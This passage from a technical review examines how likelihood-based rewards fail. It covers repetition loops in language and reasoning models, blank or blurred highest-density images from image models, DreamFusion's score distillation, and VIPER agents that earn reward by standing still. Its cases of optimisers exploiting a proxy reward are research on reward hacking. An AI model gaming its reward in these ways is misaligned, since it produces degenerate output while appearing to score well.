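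Because the search uses two models, it misses any mistake that both share. A reward that required a high probability under both models could be a partial defence. It would have excluded most of these sentences, although an optimiser could then look for text that both models wrongly score as probable.

Several features of the experiment make its results hard to extend to current systems. The texts were single eight-word English sentences, so there was no wider context to make a strange one less probable. People judged how likely they were to encounter a sentence, which is close to judging how natural it is but does not measure whether it is true or useful. Four of the five Transformers (all but GPT-2) predict missing words from both sides and do not define a single probability for a sentence. Golan and colleagues had to estimate one by filling in the words in 100 random orders and averaging,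 so some of those models' failures may come from the estimate.

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of this experiment on current large models. The procedure needs only sentence probabilities, so it would work on any model that makes them available, though a stronger model might well leave fewer such sentences to find. The nearest recent work is *Language Models Largely Exhibit Human-like Constituent Ordering Preferences* (2025), in which 126 English speakers judged the relative naturalness of 500 sentence pairs that differed in phrase order. The scores of GPT-2 and OLMo, an open model with 7 billion parameters, matched people's judgements better than those of the other models tested, which included Llama-3 and Mistral. Instruction-tuned versions often matched them less well than the base models did. However, nobody had altered these sentences to exploit a model's errors, and on unaltered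 sentences even a table of two-word frequencies can look reliable.

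## Repetition loops

Repetition loops are much easier to reach than the high-scoring bad sentences that Golan and colleagues had to search for. Many language models fall into a loop if they take the most probable token at every step (greedy decoding), and a long loop scores far higher than ordinary text of the same length.

### Loops in beam search

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, had GPT-2 continue the openings of 5,000 web documents for up to 200 tokens each. They counted a passage as a loop if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. They also gave GPT-2 a news story about unicorns in the Andes, and beam search with a width of 32 soon began repeating "Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México".

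| Source of the text | Passages ending in a loop | Perplexity under GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.28% | 12.38 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Beam search, beam of 16 | 28.94% | 1.48 |
| Ordinary sampling | 0.22% | 22.73 |
| Nucleus sampling | 0.36% | 13.13 |

A perplexity of 1.5 corresponds to an average log-probability of about −0.4 nats per token, while human text averaged about −2.5. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues proposed, draws each token from only the most probable candidates that together cover a set share of the probability (here 95%).

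Wider beams produced fewer loops, but largely because they produced shorter text. With a beam of 64 or more, GPT-2 stopped immediately after the unicorn story. This fits the results of exact search, since the output changes from a loop to empty text as the beam widens.

Holtzman and colleagues also fed GPT-2 phrases repeated several times. For the vast majority of phrases, including random ones, the phrase's probability rose with each repeat.

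### Why each repeat makes the next one more probable

In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this self-reinforcement effect in a 750-million-parameter Transformer they had trained on Wikipedia articles. They repeated a sentence 100 times and recorded the probability of every token. In the second copy, over 90% of the tokens were more probable than in the first. The average probability kept rising with further copies, then levelled off. It rose fastest for sentences that were probable to begin with, which are the sentences greedy decoding produces, but it also rose for strings of random words.

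The effect is at least as clear in later models. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, tested eleven models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on up to 200 copies. By the end, the odds in favor of a typical loop token coming next were about 400 to 1 in Llama-3.2-3B, where the effect was weakest, and 66 million to 1 in Gemma-2-9B, where it was strongest.

The usual explanation is a copying circuit. Transformers contain induction heads, which find earlier occurrences of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed them. This is useful in normal text, where names and technical terms recur. In a loop, each new copy gives the induction heads another example of the same continuation.

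Induction heads may not fully explain repetition loops. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of Google's Gemma 4 models that contribute most to loops. The layer with the strongest influence varied between looping outputs, and they found no universal loop circuit.

Another explanation is repetition in the training data. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes the main evidence, an experiment in which Li and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 on texts with different amounts of repetition. Models trained on more repetition produced more of it, and blocking attention to repeated words during training showed that the link was causal. The two explanations are compatible, because other work covered in the same review found that the frequency of repeated word pairs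 in the training data determines whether induction heads form.

Even a model with no errors should show some self-reinforcement. Suppose one document in 1,000 repeats a single line throughout, while each line in an ordinary document has only a 1 in 100 chance of repeating the line before it. After one repeat, the text is still ten times as likely to be ordinary. After two, it is ten times as likely to be the repeating kind, and after three, a thousand times as likely. A perfect model would therefore assign a high probability to further repetition.

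In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) produced this effect in a small Transformer trained on paths through a graph. When one training path in 1,000 went back and forth forever, the model's probability of going back rose towards 1 as a loop continued. Without those paths, the probability stayed roughly constant.

Loops in the data are therefore another case of the low-entropy noise that Yoshida and colleagues describe. But they probably don't fully explain the behavior of Xu and colleagues' model. Only 0.02% of sentences in its training text repeated the one before, and no document would contain a string of random words 100 times. A general tendency to copy explains the random-word result better.

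### What a loop costs

To illustrate with made-up numbers how much a loop can gain, suppose each token of ordinary text adds −2 nats to the log-likelihood. Each token of a five-token phrase also adds −2 at first, but this value halves with each repeat until it reaches a limit of −0.01. That limit corresponds to a probability of 99% per token, which is lower than the typical probabilities that Chen and Wang measured after 200 copies.

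The phrase appears 20 times in 100 tokens. The first copy has a negative log-likelihood of 10 nats, and this value halves with each copy through the eighth, for a total of 19.9 nats. The other twelve copies add 0.05 nats each. For the empty output, 9 nats is a realistic value, based on the models in which researchers have measured it.

| Output | Sum of log-probabilities | Mean per token |
|---|---|---|
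| Ordinary text, 100 tokens | −200 | −2 |
| Loop, 100 tokens | −20.5 | −0.21 |
| Empty output (only the end-of-sequence token) | −9 | −9 |

The loop has the highest mean log-likelihood, and its lead grows with length because another 100 tokens lower its total by only 1 nat. The empty output has the highest total, and no loop of this phrase can exceed it because the first copy alone lowers the total by 10 nats. If empty outputs were banned, the loop would score higher than the ordinary text on both measures.

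Ordinary sampling would find this loop occasionally. Repeating any first five tokens 19 more times has a log-probability of −10.5 nats, so about one passage in 37,000 would do so, or about 27 in a training run with a million samples. Training would not have to find a complete loop, because a single repeat already raises the log-likelihood by 5 nats and each further repeat raises it more. Rewards based on a model's own confidence or on a teacher's probabilities create the same incentive, and the teacher-based kind increased looping in Yu, Yu and colleagues' *Mismatch Matters* (2026).

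### Loops in reasoning models

Loops became less common as models grew and their training data improved, but they returned with reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. They drew 20 answers per problem and counted an answer as looping if the same long string (a 30-gram) appeared at least 20 times. These are some of the results with greedy decoding:

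| Model | Parameters | Answers that looped |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 7 billion | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 32 billion | 37% |
| OpenThinker3 | 1.5 billion | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 | 7 billion | 10% |
| QwQ, the teacher of OpenThinker3 | 32 billion | 4% |

Most models looped more often on hard problems than on easy ones. OpenThinker3-1.5B, for example, looped on 51% of its attempts at the hardest problems and 13% at the easiest.

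Looping fell as the temperature rose and largely disappeared at the higher settings, up to 1. Partly for this reason, developers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1 for reasoning models, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026).

*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives a formula for how temperature affects the chance of leaving a loop, tested on two small models, GPT-2 and Pythia-160M. With greedy decoding, each model ended in a loop on 37 of 40 prompts. At a low temperature T, the chance of leaving the loop during one repeat is close to e^(−Δ/T), where Δ is the smallest gap, anywhere in the repeated phrase, between the logit of the loop token and that of its strongest rival. Logits are the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. With a gap of 5, the formula gives a chance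 of about 1 in 150 at temperature 1 and 1 in 22,000 at temperature 0.5.

Pipis and colleagues attribute the loops mainly to errors in learning. The OpenThinker3 models learned from QwQ's answers, and a student that copied its teacher's distribution perfectly would loop no more than the teacher does. Such an error can cause a loop at a hard step. Suppose the teacher takes the correct next step with probability 0.7 and goes back over earlier work with probability 0.3. If the student cannot tell the correct step from four wrong ones, it splits the 0.7 evenly among the five, giving each 0.14. Going back, still at 0.3, is then the most probable choice, so greedy decoding picks it every time.

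For example, a temperature of 1 greatly reduced loops in the small Transformer trained on graph paths, but its paths were still 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's because it gave the correct step too little probability.

There is some evidence, though from a single problem, that real models behave similarly. Pipis and colleagues cut off one of OpenThinker3-1.5B's answers where its final loop began, then sampled 50 continuations each from the student and the teacher at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5 judged that one of the student's continuations and 34 of the teacher's contained a useful insight.

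Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) also found in *Circular Reasoning* that loops tend to start when a model gets stuck. Before the text began to repeat word for word, the model was already restating the same ideas in different words, with many sentences starting with "But" or "Wait". They built a set of 700 problems that tend to provoke loops, such as long division and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Open reasoning models looped on 15% to 62% of these problems. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two leading closed models of 2025, looped on about 5% with reasoning turned on and never looped on the AIME problems.

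Duan and colleagues report no significant link between looping and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. In Duan and colleagues' figures, the looping rate fell from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 50% at 32 billion in the DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen family, but stayed near 30% from 8 to 32 billion in the Qwen3 family. Size may matter mostly when a small model has learned from a much larger one.

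Loops also occur outside mathematics. Lazaridis and colleagues found that Gemma 4 models, released in 2026, often loop on long factual lists, even at a temperature of 0.7. The smallest model looped in seven of eight attempts to name the 88 constellations. In one attempt, the first 47 entries were mostly right and the other 41 were all "Volans". *LoopGuard* (2026) notes that researchers can also find inputs that reliably set off loops.

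### Remedies that change only how outputs are drawn

Sampling methods and repetition penalties operate during generation and don't change the model's own probabilities, so a likelihood reward computed from those probabilities would still give a repetition loop the same high score.

Truncated sampling, such as nucleus sampling, prevents many loops from starting, as the GPT-2 results show. But Chen and Wang prove that it can also trap a model in a loop. If the sampler keeps only the most likely tokens that together cover 90% of the probability, and the next token in the loop has 90% by itself, the sampler removes every alternative. Ordinary sampling always leaves some chance of escape. When Chen and Wang fed models repeated phrases, this kind of truncation had locked the models into repeating 71% to 100% of the phrases by the end, depending on the model.

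In normal use, temperature affected looping more than truncation did. This was measured by asking two models for structured output, such as tables and lists, and counting the answers that looped until they reached the 3,000-token limit.

| Sampling method | Qwen3-4B, loops in 360 answers | Llama-3.1-8B, loops in 360 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' settings (temperature 0.6, truncated) | 59 | 54 |
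| Temperature 0.6, not truncated | 53 | 40 |
| Temperature 1, not truncated | 24 | 0 |

A very small chance of escaping a loop is of little use within 3,000 tokens. The higher temperature also made Llama's answers less complete. They contained 47% of the requested items, compared with 66% under the developers' settings.

Much higher temperatures can ruin the output. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents based on Qwen3.5-9B at a temperature of 2. With nucleus sampling, the agents fixed none of 100 software issues, because the flattened distribution let in tens of thousands of unlikely tokens. With a stricter rule that excludes those tokens at any temperature, the agents fixed 51.

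Repetition penalties lower the logits of tokens that have already appeared. Chen and Wang show that the penalty has to grow with the number of repeats to guarantee escape from a loop. Under a 90% truncation rule, a loop locks when the probability of its next token reaches 90%. Subtracting a fixed 3 from that token's logit raises the threshold only to about 99.5%, and many loops exceed it. A common fixed penalty left at least 77% of the test phrases locked in ten of the eleven models. A penalty that grew with every earlier use of a token left none locked.

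Penalizing repetition can also damage good text, which sometimes needs to repeat words. With a strong penalty, one of the Gemma 4 models failed a programming task in 22 of 30 attempts. The code needed the command "writeln!" many times, and as the penalty built up, the model replaced it with "writable!", which does not exist. Lazaridis and colleagues found no such damage at a milder setting.

DRY, a method described in *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), tries to avoid this by penalising only tokens that would extend a copied passage. The penalty grows exponentially with the passage's length. But to protect formatting, DRY restarts its count of that length after every line break, colon, quotation mark or asterisk. Structured output is full of these, so the penalty may never grow large enough to break a loop. In Chen and Wang's test, DRY reduced the number of loops that reached the limit from 59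 to 31 for Qwen3-4B and from 54 to 32 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Chen and Wang added a penalty that grows with the number of times the same continuation has occurred, and no loop reached the limit in either model. DRY had also lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points, because derivations reuse the same expressions. Replacing DRY's penalty with the new one restored the accuracy, and only one of 1,800 structured answers from five models looped until the limit. The new penalty still interfered when users asked for exact repetition, though less than DRY did.

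### Remedies that change the probabilities

Further training can make the loops less probable. Unlikelihood training, which Welleck and colleagues introduced in 2019, lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared in the text. A stronger version also penalises repetition in passages the model generates.

Xu and colleagues compared it with their own method, DITTO. For DITTO, they took sentences from the training text, repeated each one many times, and trained the model to give every token half the probability it had in the previous copy. The results below are for greedy decoding. Similarity to human text is a score from 0 to 1.

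| Training | Repeated four-word sequences | Similarity to human text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 44.2% | 0.34 |
| Unlikelihood, tokens only | 28.3% | 0.57 |
| Unlikelihood, tokens and passages | 7.6% | 0.48 |
| DITTO | 22.0% | 0.77 |

Human text had 1.1% repeated sequences. The stronger unlikelihood training came closest to this, but its output often had little to do with the prompt. Switching the standard model to nucleus sampling had a larger effect than any of these methods, giving 1.4% repeated sequences and a similarity score of 0.94.

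Xu and colleagues also fed repeated sentences to the trained models, and those results matter more for a likelihood reward. After unlikelihood training, the probability of a sentence still rose with almost every copy, so a long loop would still get a high mean score. After DITTO training, the probability fell rapidly as the sentence repeated. DITTO is therefore the better protection, although the test covered only repeats of whole sentences in a small model.

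Developers still train much larger models to avoid loops. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on six Arabic-centred models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, describes a short training stage for all six that uses examples of the models' own loops.

Lazaridis and colleagues edited a few internal components of the Gemma 4 models, without further training. In the smallest model, they reversed the effect of one neuron and strengthened another. On prompts the researchers had not used to choose the edits, the number of answers with loops fell from 46 to 12 out of 384 across all four models, with no detectable loss on general tests. When allowed longer answers, the two larger models still got stuck, but now mostly in cycles of correcting themselves about facts they could not recall.

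## High-density samples from energy-based and image models

The images that image models score highest tend to be blank, blurred or garish, even when ordinary samples from the same model look realistic. They are the counterparts of the empty translation and the repetition loop. Most image models treat pixel values as continuous, so they give each image a probability density (probability per unit of volume) rather than a probability.

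### Energy-based models

An energy-based model is a neural network that turns an image x into a single number, the energy E(x). Low energy means high density:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

Dividing exp(−E(x)) by the normalising constant Z, its integral over all possible images, makes the total probability 1. Nobody can compute Z for a large network, so training cannot use the likelihood directly, as *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models* (2021) explains. But a likelihood reward doesn't need Z. The log-density is −E(x) − log Z, and log Z is the same for every image, so −E(x) ranks images in the same order as the log-density does.

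Training updates the network's weights using the difference between two averages of the energy's gradient with respect to those weights, one over training images and the other over samples from the model. Each update lowers the energy of the training images and raises the energy of the samples, and the two effects cancel once the samples match the training images.

The samples usually come from Langevin sampling:

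1. Start from some image, such as random noise.
2. Compute how the energy would change if each pixel changed slightly.
3. Move all the pixels a small step in the direction that lowers the energy.
4. Add a little fresh noise to every pixel.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

With step size ε and standard Gaussian noise z, one step is

x_new = x − (ε²/2) ∂E/∂x + εz

The noise keeps the chain of images from descending to a nearby minimum of the energy and staying there. If the steps are small and the chain runs long enough, it visits images approximately in proportion to their density under p. The noise therefore acts as an entropy bonus of weight 1. However, running the chain long enough can take a very large number of steps, and training needs new samples at every update.

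### Short chains and long chains

Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues (2019), in *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*, trained models on small images of faces, flowers and other subjects, using 100 Langevin steps from noise at each update. After training, 100 steps from noise produced varied and realistic images, but much longer chains produced oversaturated images with far lower energy than the training images. The same was true of every earlier model of this kind that they examined.

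Long chains sample p more accurately than short ones, so most of the model's probability must lie on the oversaturated images. The chain passes through the realistic images on its way there. Nijkamp and colleagues confirmed this in two dimensions, where they knew the true distribution. The short-run samples matched that distribution well, but the learned density was wrong and sharply concentrated.

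A one-dimensional example shows how training can settle on such a model. Suppose x must lie between −20 and 20, the training data lie close to 0 and average 0, and every chain starts at 10 and runs for 100 steps. The energy is E(x) = sx, and training can change only the slope s. With ε = 1 and no added noise, each step moves x down by s/2. Training settles at s = 0.2, where each step is 0.1 and every chain ends at 0. The samples then have the same average as the data, so the training gradient is zero.

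But the energy keeps falling beyond 0. The density at −20 is 55 times the density at 0, about 86% of the probability lies below −10, and only 0.7% lies within 1 of the data. An optimiser that took 300 steps instead of 100 would reach −20 and score 4 nats higher than the data. Training never raised the energy there because no sample reached that region.

Nijkamp and colleagues found similar behaviour in real networks, which can learn much more complicated energies. When the noise was weak, the network learned an energy just steep enough to move samples from noise to data in exactly the number of steps available. A companion paper by Nijkamp, Zhu and colleagues (2019), *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model*, measured the steepness for different chain lengths on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Image quality is measured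 by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better.

| Steps per chain | Average gradient of the energy | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.78 | 213 |
| 10 | 3.85 | 183 |
| 25 | 1.76 | 92 |
| 50 | 0.97 | 68 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 64 |

The shortest chains needed the steepest energies. They also needed more noise in the training images to keep training stable, and this added noise accounts for some of the difference in quality.

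The companion paper proposes keeping the 100-step sampler as the generator and discarding the energy. It calls the result a "wrong sampler of a wrong model", though its samples match the data in the features that the network measures. On celebrity faces, a larger version reached an FID of 23, against 33 for DCGAN, a well-known image generator at the time. Good samples are therefore no evidence that the energy would make a good reward.

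Better training can make long chains produce realistic samples. Nijkamp and colleagues did this by tuning the noise carefully and letting the chains come close to convergence before each update. Chains that started from fresh noise needed about 20,000 steps, but 500 were enough when each chain resumed where it had last stopped, using a store of 10,000 images.

This removes errors that a long noisy chain would reach. An optimiser without the noise still moves towards the mode, which can be a bad sample even when the model is accurate, as with text.

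### Simple images score highest

Other image models have densities that can be computed, so researchers can compare their scores directly. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and used it to score other images. Glow is a flow model, an invertible network that turns images into Gaussian noise and back, and it gives every image an exact density. The scores are in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 log-density divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower number means a higher density.

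| Images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training images | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10, test images | 3.464 |
| House numbers (the SVHN collection) | 2.389 |
| Constant images | 0.589 |

Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so a constant image scores about 6,100 nats more than the average test photograph. The house numbers also scored higher than the photographs under two other types of image model, a variational autoencoder and a PixelCNN, which predicts pixels one after another. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers did not score CIFAR-10 higher than the house numbers.

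Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the higher likelihood of house numbers to variance. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less around them. Under a standard Gaussian, the log-density falls by half the squared distance from the centre. In 3,072 dimensions, a typical sample lies about 55 units from the centre and scores about 1,536 nats less, so moving an image towards the average raises its score. Making the photographs greyer did raise their likelihood under Glow.

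Requiring a high probability under several models is a partial defence for text, but it would not help here. Nalisnick and colleagues averaged the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models, and the gap hardly changed because all five had the same fault.

In a follow-up, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues suggested checking whether an input's likelihood is typical rather than high. Their test caught several of the difficult cases. Used as a reward, it would have the same weakness as it does for text, because faults that raise the likelihood can offset faults that lower it.

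In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) searched for the highest-density images of diffusion models. These models learn to remove noise from images. They generate an image by starting from pure noise and removing it gradually, often adding a little fresh noise at each step. The search runs the usual sampler down to a chosen noise level, then continues without adding fresh noise. This finds the most probable clean image exactly only if the data are Gaussian, but it worked well as an approximation. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, none of 512 ordinary samples from the same noisy image had a higher likelihood than the image the search found.

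The images' appearance depended on when the fresh noise stopped. Stopping it early, at a high noise level, gave blank images. Stopping it at a moderate level gave cartoon-like drawings, and stopping it late gave blurred pictures. The training sets of faces, churches and everyday objects contained no cartoons.

Karczewski and colleagues also found that blurring real photographs of faces always raised their likelihood, and that stronger blur raised it more. Across 1,344 images at seven levels of blur, from none to extreme, the model's log-density had a 97% correlation with how far the image could be compressed as a PNG file. The wide range of blur probably inflates this correlation, because it spreads out both quantities. The result still suggests that smooth images have higher density because details such as hair or leaves can fall in countless ways, each with a low density, while a smooth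 version lies near the middle of them all.

In the earlier example of the misspelled story, the most probable text was better than a typical sample because it left out the random mistakes. The most probable image also leaves out random detail, but that detail is part of what makes a picture look real. *Devil is in the Details* (2025) controls how much detail samples contain by guiding them towards higher or lower density.

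### Density depends on the coordinates

There is a more basic objection to using density as a reward. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that density changes when the same data are written in different coordinates. If an invertible function f stretches the space around a point, the same probability covers more volume and the density there falls. In one dimension, with z = f(x),

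density of z = density of x / |f′(x)|

Suppose an image has a single pixel, whose brightness x lies between 0 and 1 with probability density 2x. Someone could record x² or x⁴ instead, since x can be recovered from either.

| Brightness x | Density if recorded as x | Density if recorded as x² | Density if recorded as x⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.62 |

The bright pixel has nine times the density of the dark one in the first column, the same density in the second, and about one eightieth the density in the third. Only the coordinates differ between columns. The probability of a brightness between 0.85 and 0.95 is 18% in every column, because the probability of a range does not depend on the coordinates.

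Le Lan and Dinh prove that even with a perfect density model, a change of coordinates can produce almost any ranking of points by density. In two or more dimensions, such a change can swap the densities of two chosen points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Typicality tests have the same weakness. The choice of pixel encoding therefore partly determines which image gets the highest likelihood reward.

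Changing coordinates from x to f(x) does not affect the ratio of two densities, because both change by the same factor. It also does not affect the reverse KL, which corresponds to an entropy bonus of weight 1. At any other weight b, the change adds (b − 1) times the average of log |f′(x)| to the objective, and the best policy can change.

Token probabilities, unlike densities, do not depend on a choice of coordinates. A language model assigns probability to discrete outcomes, and renumbering the vocabulary does not change those probabilities. If the empty translation is more probable than every real one, it remains so under any renumbering. Le Lan and Dinh add that someone still has to decide which outputs count as different. A meaning that can be worded a thousand ways has its probability divided among those wordings, and would score much higher if they were counted as one output.

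The choice of coordinates also cannot fully explain the house-number result. The PixelCNN in that study assigned probabilities to discrete pixel values, as a language model does to tokens, and it still scored the house-number images above the photographs it was trained on.

### Training a generator against a frozen image model

Poole, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *DreamFusion*, used a frozen image model to create three-dimensional objects from text. The object is a neural radiance field, a small network that stores the colour and opacity of every point in a scene. The scorer is Imagen, Google's text-to-image diffusion model. The method, called score distillation, repeats these steps 15,000 times for each prompt:

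1. Choose a random camera position and light, and render a picture of the object.
2. Add random noise to the picture.
3. Have Imagen predict the noise, given the noisy picture and the prompt.
4. Subtract the real noise from the prediction, which gives a direction for changing the picture.
5. Change the object so that its picture moves in the direction that Imagen makes more probable.

Poole and colleagues show that this minimises a weighted reverse KL between the distribution of noisy pictures of the object and the diffusion model's distribution of noisy images. For a single object, the noise around each picture has a fixed spread and therefore a fixed entropy, so minimising the KL maximises the average log-density of the noisy pictures under the model and does not reward variety.

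The objects were recognisable, but often oversaturated and too smooth, and different random starts gave nearly the same result. Some also exploited the fact that Imagen evaluates each image separately. A simplified version of the system produced a bulldog with several faces, which looks right from many sides. At times the optimiser painted the whole scene onto a flat surface. Adding words such as "back view" to the prompt, varying the light and sometimes rendering without colour improved the shapes.

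Guidance, a standard technique that strengthens the influence of the prompt, may explain the garish colours, so they are not necessarily the diffusion model's mode. *Text-to-3D Generation using Jensen-Shannon Score Distillation* (2025) notes that earlier work blamed reverse KL for them. DreamFusion set the guidance weight to 100, where image generation commonly uses 7.5. At that setting, the score is in effect 101 times the log-density given the prompt, minus 100 times the log-density without it, which is far from the model's own likelihood. *VividDreamer* (2024) attributes the oversaturation to this large weight and the smoothness to errors in the method's one-step reconstruction of the image.

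The strongest evidence against the mode explanation comes from *Mean-Shift Distillation for Diffusion Mode Seeking* (Thamizharasan, Chatzis and colleagues, 2025), which tested score distillation on two-dimensional data with a known density and an exact noise predictor. On one data set, the results had an average log-density of −36.2, compared with +1.9 for ordinary samples, so the optimiser had ended at points that were very improbable under the target distribution. A later version, *Mean Shift Distillation for Diffusion Mode Seeking* (2026), states that score distillation is not mode-seeking.

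DreamFusion therefore exploits, at least in part, a poor approximation to the likelihood. Thamizharasan and colleagues propose a replacement that does climb the density, and it produced sharper images. This need not conflict with the blurred images that Karczewski and colleagues found, because the method climbs to a nearby peak and may never reach the highest one.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *ProlificDreamer*, proposed a variational remedy, which optimises a distribution over objects instead of a single one. In practice they keep up to four objects for each prompt and train a second diffusion model on pictures of them. The update then replaces the real noise in step 4 with the second model's prediction:

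update direction = frozen model's prediction − second model's prediction

The first term pulls the pictures towards images that are probable under the frozen model, and the second pushes them away from what the objects already look like. The terms cancel when the two models' predictions match, so in theory the best distribution of pictures is the frozen model's own distribution rather than its mode. DreamFusion's method is the special case where the distribution puts all its probability on one object.

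The new method gave more detailed and varied results without needing extreme guidance. In tests on flat images, which rule out problems with three-dimensional shape, it produced realistic pictures at a guidance weight of 7.5, while score distillation still produced oversaturated, smooth ones.

It is less clear how much of this comes from rewarding variety. *Taming Mode Collapse in Score Distillation for Text to 3D Generation* (2024) argues that the entropy in ProlificDreamer's objective is in effect fixed, so it does nothing to make an object look different from different sides, and adds an entropy term that depends on the object. Wang and colleagues report that the second model can help even with a single object, which suggests that some of the improvement comes from a more accurate update direction.

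### Energy-based models of text

Energies can also score whole texts. The common design is a residual model, which multiplies a language model's probability for a text y by exp(−E(y)), so the energy only has to correct the language model's mistakes. *Entriever* (2025) describes two main ways to train energy-based language models: maximum likelihood with sampling, as for images, and noise-contrastive estimation, which trains the network to tell real text from text drawn from a known source. Both methods correct the energy mainly around the samples they compare with real text, so a low-energy string that never appears among those samples could keep its low energy after training.

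Current systems limit the damage from degenerate low-energy texts by using the energy only to choose among a limited set of candidates. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) lists reranking finished candidates as one common use. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) also covers text diffusion models that use an energy at every denoising step. In the procedure that *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025) describes, the diffusion model proposes k candidate texts, and the sampler picks one with probability proportional to exp(−E). A degenerate text with a very low energy can be picked only if it is among the k candidates, whereas a policy trained to minimise the same energy would not be restricted to such a set.

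Some newer designs give the energy a larger role. *OpenEBFM* (2026) attaches an energy output and a token output to the same Transformer and uses the energy to refine the model's text. *NRGPT* (2025) finds each token by taking a fixed number of steps down an energy landscape, and training requires only that the last step end at the real token. The 100-step image samplers had much the same requirement, and their energies kept falling after the last step. If the same is true of text, running such a model for more steps than in training could lower the energy and make the text worse.

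## Agents rewarded for predictable observations

A robot or game-playing agent chooses an action, the environment produces the next observation, and the reward is the likelihood of that observation under the model. Because the agent can't write the observations directly, it can raise its reward only through the actions available to it, but these usually include doing nothing.

### Learning from videos of experts

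*Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues, 2023) introduced VIPER, which trains an agent to behave like the experts in a set of videos without using a record of the experts' actions or a task reward.

1. Train a video model on the expert recordings. An encoder turns each frame into a grid of discrete codes, and a Transformer learns to predict the codes one at a time, much as a language model predicts tokens.
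2. Freeze the model and let the agent act.
3. After each action, reward the agent with the log-likelihood of the new frame given the earlier ones, plus an exploration bonus of weight β:

r_t = log p(x_t+1 | x_1, …, x_t) + β × bonus_t

Escontrela and colleagues use the reverse-KL argument to justify the bonus as a way to match the experts' whole distribution of behaviour, not just its mode. But the bonuses they used are only proxies for entropy. One rewards reaching situations where several learned predictors disagree, and the other rewards novelty. Both tend to shrink as situations become familiar, whereas a true entropy bonus would not.

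The researchers tested VIPER on 28 tasks, of which 15 used simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control Suite, 7 were Atari games and 6 used a simulated robot arm. On the Control Suite and Atari tasks, it performed nearly as well as agents trained on the real task reward. On the arm tasks, where the real reward was very sparse, it did better than those agents. When the researchers removed the exploration bonus in the Control Suite tasks, the policy's behaviour collapsed.

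The reward also depended on details unrelated to skill. In the expert videos of Pong, the opponent's score was always zero. Once an opponent scored against a learning agent, the scoreboard no longer looked like anything in the training videos, and the agent began to play erratically. Hiding the scoreboard from the model made play more stable.

### Why standing still scores well

On the arm tasks, the video model gave high likelihood to recordings in which nothing moved, and the trained arms rarely moved. This behavior is analogous to the repetition loop in text. Agents also often settled into a stationary pose when Escontrela and colleagues replaced the video model with one that predicts a compressed description of the next frame.

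This can happen even if the model is accurate. Suppose that, in the recordings, an arm pauses in 2% of frames and otherwise makes one of 100 equally common movements, regardless of the previous frame. An accurate model assigns 2% probability to a pause and 0.98% to each movement, so a pause scores −3.9 nats and any movement −4.6. Over 100 frames, an arm that never moves scores −391 nats, while the experts average −461. The motionless recording is the most probable one under the model, like the run of all heads in the coin example.

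An entropy bonus can remove the advantage of standing still. The experts' behaviour has an entropy of 4.6 nats per frame and the motionless arm's behaviour has zero, so imitating the experts scores higher if the bonus has a weight above about 0.15.

An agent can also be rewarded for standing still when the experts move slowly. Suppose the experts advance by one visible step every fourth frame, and the model sees only the previous frame. It correctly gives "no change" a probability of 75%. Standing still then scores −0.29 nats per frame, while the experts average −0.56. If the model instead uses only every fourth frame, the experts move between each frame and the next, so the model gives an unchanged picture a very low probability.

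Escontrela and colleagues made this change on the arm tasks, using only every fourth frame for both training and scoring, and found that it helped. They suspect the problem came partly from the high frame rate and the arm's slow start in the demonstrations. Giving the model a longer history also improved performance in the control tasks, up to a point. In the slow-movement example, a longer history would let the model predict when the next step was due.

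### Other rewards from video models

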